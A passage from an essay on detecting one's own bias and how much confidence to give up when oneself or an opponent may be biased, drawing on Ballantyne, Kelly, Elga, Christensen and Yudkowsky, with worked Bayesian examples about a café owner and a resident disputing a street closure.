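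The closest method that involves no deception is to show people a real algorithm trained on their own choices. Participants who saw one also recognised more bias in its ratings than in their own. Someone who has made hundreds of similar decisions could train an algorithm on those, since a large number of decisions can reveal a pattern that no single one would show. In 2015, for example, Amazon tested and soon scrapped a program for sorting job applications because it favoured those that seemed to come from men. Morewedge attributes the program's preference to bias in the managers' earlier decisions.

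People may not notice that an algorithm is biased, though. In hiring, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a very short summary of a candidate's suitability may lead people to accept a biased decision without checking it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people also became more biased themselves after working with a biased algorithm. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. People would therefore be safer looking at an algorithm's version of their decisions only after making them.

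Telling people that a computer has found bias in their decisions may not persuade them to change. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), many participants who got this feedback were not motivated to change, because they were confident that they were fair or disagreed with the system's idea of fairness. Other participants, who got guidance that made them review their criteria, became less confident in their decisions, and 19 of 49 noticed a bias in their criteria. The disputants in the mock lawsuit likewise responded better to listing the weaknesses in their own case than to a warning.

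A writer can also put a draft away for a few weeks and hope to read it as a stranger would. Many of Trouche's participants failed to recognise an argument they had written minutes earlier, but the researchers had told them that somebody else wrote it. A writer who returns to an old draft knows whose it is and usually still agrees with it. In the second experiment, people who reconsidered a problem knowing that the answer was theirs kept right and wrong answers about equally often. A longer break might work better, particularly if the writer has changed their mind in the meantime, but the experiment did not test one.

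A person could also ask how they would judge their own argument if a rival had made it, much as people who consider the opposite ask how they would judge a study with a different result. The evidence for this method is indirect. *It's Probably Mine* cites research in which people became more receptive to advice when they took another person's perspective.

Judging oneself and somebody else side by side might also help. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports three replications of a study by Pronin and Kugler, who had found that people consider their own lives and decisions less predictable than other people's. The effect was smaller than in the original study, and weak or absent when the same participants rated both themselves and others. The direct comparison seems to have made people correct themselves. This does not work reliably for bias, however. People in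 the blind-spot surveys rated themselves and others together and still claimed to be less biased.

Removing names is easier in a group. If several colleagues write recommendations and somebody circulates them unsigned, readers can't favour a friend's, although they will probably recognise their own. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) studied a precaution that a person can take alone: choosing not to see details such as race or age when screening job applicants. This keeps a bias out of the decision, so nobody has to find it afterwards. But people are bad at judging their own susceptibility to bias and tend to miss some of the details that could cause it, so they may see little need to hide anything.

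Asking a critic to judge an argument requires no deception, because the critic really is judging someone else's argument. A critic who also disagrees with the conclusion is in a position much like the one that made Trouche's participants stricter. Mercier also cites studies in which people who had encountered counterarguments in a discussion were less biased when they later reasoned alone.

Critics can be wrong too. Suppose that a critic is as discerning as the participants in Trouche's first experiment, who rejected 41 per cent of the arguments for right answers and 66 per cent of those for wrong ones. An author thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that their answer is right, and the critic then rejects the argument for it. The author's confidence should fall to

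(0.8 × 0.41) / (0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.66) = 71 per cent

If the critic had accepted the argument, the author's confidence should have risen to 87 per cent. A single critic's verdict is therefore fairly weak evidence. The critic's reasons can be much stronger evidence, because the author can check them. Anyone who points out that the shop may sell organic pears has shown that the argument fails, even if they have wrongly rejected many good arguments before.

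Authors can usually choose who reads their work and may prefer people who think as they do. These readers are likely to miss the same faults because they agree with the conclusion. The manager who turned down a potential rival would probably learn more from a colleague who had wanted to hire the applicant. That colleague may have motives too, but the manager can check whether the applicant's reference is as strong as the colleague claims.

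## What suspected bias should do to confidence on a contested question

A critic who disagrees with a conclusion may notice faults that its author missed, but may also have an interest in finding them. Suppose a town council proposes to close a shopping street to cars. A woman who owns a café on the street thinks the closure would reduce the shops' takings, and a man who lives above one of the shops thinks it would not. They have read the same studies of street closures in other towns and are equally good at understanding them. She suspects his view comes from wanting a quieter street, and he suspects hers comes from fear of losing customers.

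Both suspicions are reasonable, since even being randomly assigned a side can bias people's estimates. But the café owner still has to decide how confident to be in her own opinion and how much weight to give his.

### Explaining an opinion instead of answering it

The two of them could easily stop discussing takings and argue about each other's motives. C. S. Lewis named this habit "Bulverism" in a 1944 essay reprinted in *God in the Dock*. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains the mistake without having shown that there is one. Lewis thought this was the wrong order. If a man believes he has a large bank balance, examining his psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to check his accounts, and it makes sense to ask why he made a mistake only if they find one.

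That advice works well when someone can check the accounts. The café owner and the resident can't, because the street is still open and the results from other towns vary. They have to rely partly on their own judgement of the studies, and a motive is relevant to how reliable that judgement is. The resident's motive may be a reason to give his opinion less weight, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

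Another difficulty is that people can accuse almost anybody of almost any bias. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses himself as an example. Critics could suspect him of a conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal bias because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. The café owner might oppose the closure because she fears for her trade, or favour it because she could put tables in the road. The resident might favour it for the quiet, or oppose it because he wants to park outside his door.

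Alexander adds that people have no clear rule for what a personal stake implies. When a teacher opposes a cut in teachers' pay, they can say that the teacher is biased or that the teacher understands the subject better than a plumber does. His most extreme example is King Edward debating a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has much more at stake, but it would be perverse to discount his opinion for that reason. Alexander suspects that people treat a stake as a source of insight when their own side has it and as a source of bias when the other side does.

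However, naming a bias on each side does not make the two equally strong. The café owner's income depends on her trade, and the hope of a few outdoor tables probably doesn't outweigh that. Alexander himself accepts arguments about bias when they provide surprising information, when somebody has measured the bias, or when a less biased source is available. For example, someone who learns that a drug's manufacturer paid for a trial can look for independent trials.

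### What it takes to set an opponent aside

Philosophers use the term "debunking" for giving less weight to an opinion because you think its holder is biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what would justify this. He defines a bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on some question, so a biased person may still be right. To debunk the resident's opinion, the café owner needs a good reason to think the resident has such a tendency.

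She might start from her own view that the closure would hurt trade and conclude that the resident is wrong. Since he has read the studies and can understand them, she could argue, only bias explains his mistake. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would work against anyone, including people who know far more than she does. As long as she had any reason for her opinion, she would never have to change it when someone disagreed.

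Sometimes the evidence is so strong that only a bias could explain why an informed person rejects it. Ballantyne borrows the example of the Flat Earth Society, some of whose members are clever and have seen the photographs from space. But he thinks few of the disagreements people care about are like this. A handful of conflicting studies about shopping streets is not nearly such strong evidence.

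The café owner could instead point to something known to bias people. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You attend a music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents are seldom impartial about their children's playing.

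Even this takes more than knowing that he is the father. He might also be a professional judge of such contests, trained not to favour his own students. Ballantyne therefore thinks people should look for anything that might counteract a bias before they discount an opinion. They seldom do, because they expect people who disagree with them to be biased and look for signs that confirm it. The café owner knows that the resident wants a quiet street, but she may never have asked whether he used to run a shop.

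The café owner may also be wrong about what biases people. Ballantyne mentions research in which spouses expected each other to claim more credit than they actually claimed. He adds that people tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. A cyclist who crashes on a corner looks reckless, but may be a good rider who was late for an appointment. If the resident dismisses a study that the café owner likes, she may think he is being stubborn when he has noticed a real flaw.

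A more basic problem is that she has a stake too. If an interest in the street is enough to debunk his opinion, it also debunks hers. She could infer that the resident is the biased one only if she knew that she was unbiased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton reasons roughly this way about colleagues who disagree with him. He thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and admits that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk".

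Ballantyne objects that this confidence may come from the bias blind spot. He compares people in this position to the pilot of a small plane above 10,000 feet, an analogy he credits to the philosopher Adam Elga. At that height the pilot may be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning without making it feel any worse. If she calculates that she has enough fuel, she shouldn't trust the answer just because the calculation seems sound, and repeating it won't help. She needs evidence that a lack of oxygen can't distort, such as a reading from an oxygen detector.

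A reliable way of removing bias would serve the same purpose, but Ballantyne doubts that many people have one. Drawing on the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, he explains that people can correct a bias only if they notice it, want to correct it, know how it works and have enough control over their thinking to do so. He also cites a warning that considering the opposite can backfire, because people who struggle to think of arguments against their view may conclude that it was right.

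Ballantyne accepts that people can sometimes debunk an opinion, as in the case of Aksel's father. In harder cases, he concludes, they usually can't justify dismissing their opponents and should be less confident in their own controversial opinions than they might have thought. His argument shows that the café owner's feeling of being unbiased is a poor reason to think she is unbiased. It can't show that she is biased, because it draws on the psychology of people in general.

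### How much confidence to give up

Ballantyne does not say how far confidence should fall, but a simplified calculation gives some idea. Suppose the café owner begins with no opinion, so she thinks it 50 per cent likely that the closure would hurt trade, and that people with no stake reach the right conclusion from evidence like this 80 per cent of the time. If she had no stake and concluded that the closure would hurt trade, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and she should be 80 per cent confident.

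But she does have a stake. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it would have led her to this conclusion whatever the studies had found. If the closure really would hurt trade, the probability that she would say so is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

If the closure would not hurt trade, the probability that she would still say so is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The likelihood ratio is now 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and her confidence should be 60 per cent. The table gives the results for other chances of bias.

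| Chance that she would have favoured her own side regardless | Likelihood ratio of her conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The reduction applies only to her own judgement. If an economist with no interest in the street had also predicted a loss of trade, she could give that prediction its full weight. She also wouldn't have to discount her own judgement if it had gone against her interest. Fear of losing customers can't explain why a café owner concludes that the closure would be harmless, so the likelihood ratio for that conclusion is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 4, and she could be 80 per cent confident in it.

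She also has to account for the resident's opinion. If she thinks he is just as likely to be biased as she is, his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the other direction, and her confidence returns to 50 per cent. If she is certain that he would have supported the closure whatever the studies had found, she can ignore his opinion, but she is still only 60 per cent confident, because his bias doesn't restore the 20 points she lost because of her own stake.

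The 50 per cent chance of bias is the hardest figure to justify. One way to estimate it is to compare people who have seen the same evidence but have opposite interests. Suppose that 70 per cent of café owners and 20 per cent of residents think that closures hurt trade. If the two groups are otherwise alike and equally prone to bias, the 50-point gap is the share of people in each group who would favour their own side whatever the evidence, because the others' opinions don't depend on their interests.

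But café owners may know more about trade than residents do, which could produce a gap without any bias. Among the tournament debaters, who drew their sides at random, the gap in factual beliefs was only about 7 percentage points. That suggests a smaller correction, although a livelihood may well influence beliefs more than fifteen minutes of preparation does.

### Disagreement as a sign of bias

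The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks that the café owner's opinion about the street can itself give her a reason to suspect the resident. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm, such as the norm of accuracy. He compares a biased person to an archer who usually misses low and to the left because of a fault in his technique, unlike a merely unskilled archer, who misses just as often but in every direction.

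If the café owner is right that closures hurt trade, a resident who finds fault with every study that supports this is erring consistently in one direction. Kelly argues that in many disagreements people are rationally required to regard their opponents as biased, even if they know nothing about how the opponents reached their views. Psychologists have treated this view of opponents as naive realism, but Kelly thinks it is partly a matter of consistency. By the same reasoning, the resident must regard the café owner as biased, which Kelly believes is why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations.

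A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a pattern of mistakes need not be a bias. A basketball referee who misunderstands a rule may repeatedly make the same wrong call, but if he makes it against both teams, he is incompetent, not biased. The resident could likewise have misunderstood a statistic that appears in all the studies.

How much reason for suspicion does the disagreement provide? Suppose that the café owner has assessed the evidence on its merits, with no bias at all, and is rightly 80 per cent confident. Before hearing the resident's opinion, she thought there was a 50 per cent chance that he would support the closure regardless. He then says that it would do no harm. An unbiased resident would have said this with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the chance that he is biased rises to

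0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 76 per cent

If she had no opinion about the street, it would have risen to 67 per cent, because he took the side that suits him. So Kelly is right that her view of the merits gives her some reason to suspect him, but that view adds only 9 points here.

Elga and Christensen would object if she used this extra suspicion to discount what he says. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends the principle that people should assess an opponent's reliability independently of their own reasoning about the disputed question. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, lists Elga on the same side of the debate and Kelly on the other. In Elga's version, people consider what chance they would have given themselves, before thinking about the question, of being right if they and this opponent disagreed. The café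 owner and the resident are equally informed and both have a stake, so she would probably have said 50 per cent.

The numbers support part of this principle. If the unbiased café owner uses her original 50 per cent estimate of the resident's bias, his disagreement should lower her confidence from 80 to 73 per cent. If she uses the 76 per cent figure, her confidence falls only to 77 per cent. The 77 per cent answer is wrong because she has used her own opinion twice, first to reach 80 per cent and then to discount the evidence against it. The policy supporter who marked down an unwelcome study made the same mistake.

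She can still rely on her own reading of the studies, which took her to 80 per cent, as long as she doesn't use it again when she decides how much the resident's opinion is worth. The principle also allows her to suspect the resident of bias. His wish for a quiet street is a reason to doubt his opinion whatever closures do to trade, and her wish to keep her customers is likewise a reason to doubt hers.

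But it can be hard to find enough independent grounds. Elga recognised that people who disagree about a moral or political question usually disagree about many related ones. If the café owner and the resident also disagree about parking, buses and whether the council is honest, she may be unable to judge how reliable he is without relying on an opinion he would reject.

Kelly also argues that someone who really is unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to resist doubts than someone who is biased, even if neither can prove anything to the other. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies with the example of Truenorth, a man with an inborn sense of direction that he has no reason to believe in. He points north ten times out of ten after being blindfolded and spun round, but if he doesn't know he is reliable, he is no more rational in trusting himself than somebody who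 guesses.

In *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, Matheson (2024) also denies that unbiased people can rely on their own lack of bias to conclude that their opponents are biased. He thinks Kelly neglects the common intuition that a person can be as rational as anyone else even if a demon deceives them about everything. If that is correct, an unbiased café owner and a biased one may be entitled to the same confidence when they have the same evidence and find the same thoughts when they look inward.

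Whoever is right about rationality, the café owner can't follow advice that depends on whether she is biased until she knows whether she is. Kelly considers introspection necessarily unreliable for finding this out, and calls the habit of attributing bias to able opponents "extremely suspicious". He also suggests that biases reinforce themselves. If the café owner started out biased, she will trust other traders more than residents, and what the traders tell her will make her more certain. An unbiased person who trusts the right sources will become more accurate in much the same way, and the two processes may be hard to tell apart for the person going through them.

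### Three objections to lowering confidence

The café owner may be biased when she estimates how likely she and the resident are to be biased. If she gives herself a 10 per cent chance of bias and the resident a 50 per cent chance, she ends up 66 per cent confident, whereas equal estimates would have left her at 50 per cent. She could try to correct for this too, but that correction might also be biased, as might every further one.

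Yet an imperfect correction can still be an improvement. Suppose that her real chance of bias is 50 per cent and she admits to only 25. Leaving the resident aside, she should be 60 per cent confident. She will instead be 68 per cent confident, but without any correction she would have been 80 per cent confident. She can also limit the problem by using the same figure for both of them, unless she has a reason for using different ones that she would accept if he gave it. Ballantyne points out that editors and deans step aside from decisions in which they have an interest. She could similarly ask someone who lives and works elsewhere to choose both figures.

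Another objection is that this kind of doubt defeats itself. The philosophers Mugg and Khalidi observe that people have to rely on their own reasoning to find out whether they are rational. Lewis used a similar argument against Freudians and Marxists who dismissed other people's beliefs as products of psychology or class. He argued that if such causes discredit every belief, they also discredit Freudianism and Marxism.

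Bernáth and Tőzsér (2021), in *The biased nature of philosophical beliefs in the light of peer disagreement*, argue that the leading experts on a philosophical question are about equally informed, able and resistant to bias, so their disagreement must come from something that has no bearing on the truth, such as what each of them would like to be true. Philosophers therefore have a strong reason to be much less confident in their disputed beliefs. But the experts will never agree about this argument either, so anyone who accepts it has a strong reason to doubt it. Bernáth and Tőzsér do not accept the conclusion, though they can't say which premise is wrong.

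The principle that Elga and Christensen defend has a similar problem, because able philosophers reject it. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* imagines a supporter of the principle replying that these critics have a blind spot about disagreement, since they don't accept the arguments for giving equal weight to both sides. The principle forbids that reply, because it judges the critics by their position on the question in dispute.

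The café owner's doubt is much narrower. She suspects her judgement of one question because she has money at stake in it, and she has no such reason to distrust her arithmetic or the experiments on mock lawsuits. The pilot can doubt her fuel calculation and still trust the oxygen detector. The objection is serious for somebody who concludes that all human reasoning is biased, but it doesn't give people with a stake in one question a reason to ignore that stake.

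People can also doubt themselves too much. An explanation that makes the café owner look selfish may seem honest because it is painful to accept, but that doesn't make it true. The north-eastern students who felt irritated by an admissions proposal suspected themselves of a bias that had apparently not changed their opinions. Kelly mentions overcompensation as a common way people become biased by trying not to be. An employer worried about favouring a friend, for instance, may treat the friend worse than the other applicants.

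In the calculation above, even if the café owner were certain she was biased, her confidence would fall only to 50 per cent, where she started. If her fear of losing customers would have produced the same opinion whether or not it was right, the opinion is not evidence for either side. She would be overcorrecting if guilt about her motives led her to support the closure.

She could reasonably fall below 50 per cent if her wish had influenced her judgement without determining it. Suppose she feels 60 per cent confident, which is odds of 1.5, and her wish has had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Without the wish, her odds would be 0.75, or 43 per cent. But to make this correction, she would have to know how strong the wish's effect was. If the ratio was really only 1.2, about what the experiment with uninformative political messages suggests, she should be 56 per cent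 confident, and her correction has left her 13 points too low.

### Turning knowledge of bias against other people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) that people may use what they learn about bias mainly against their opponents. He gave the example of telling his mother that experts who say they are 99 per cent sure are right only about 70 per cent of the time. When he added that she should apply this skepticism evenly, including to herself, she replied that the idea was great and that she would use it all the time.

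Yudkowsky uses the term "Fully General Counterargument" for an objection that works against any opinion. He had told an acquaintance that clever people can be especially good at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something the acquaintance disliked, the acquaintance accused him of doing this, but didn't point to any flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky now always tries to explain how people might misuse the idea of overconfidence before he teaches them about it.

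He means these stories as a warning, and they can't show how often knowing about bias makes people less fair. He also cites a study in which politically knowledgeable people were more biased, but later experiments mostly haven't found that skilled reasoners are more partisan. The mock lawsuit does give his main worry some support, because warning disputants about self-serving bias made them suspect it only in their opponents.

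A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes an exchange between the reviewer, who opposed abortion, and a university colleague who supported abortion rights. She told him she didn't see how he could teach the subject fairly. He asked whether she would be just as puzzled about a teacher who shared her view. "But that's different," she said, and went back to her office. Anyone about to accuse an opponent of bias can ask themselves the same question, which is similar to asking how they would have judged a study with the opposite result.

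Alexander thinks arguments about bias are most useful when people apply them to themselves. People know more about their own history than a stranger does, and they are less likely to invent a bias just to win an argument. They can also act on a suspicion of bias instead of only denying it or giving in to it. For example, Alexander thinks he may be biased against communism because many communists he met were unpleasant to him, so he reads communist books and looks for the best arguments in them.

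The café owner could do something similar by asking the resident which study he finds most convincing and reading it again. She knows things about her trade that he doesn't, but he will discount them because of her stake as long as he has to take her word for them. She could ask customers for a month how they got to the café, after agreeing with him what the answers would imply. If most walk, she has less to fear from the closure than she thought. If most drive, he has a reason to worry about her takings that doesn't depend on trusting her judgement.
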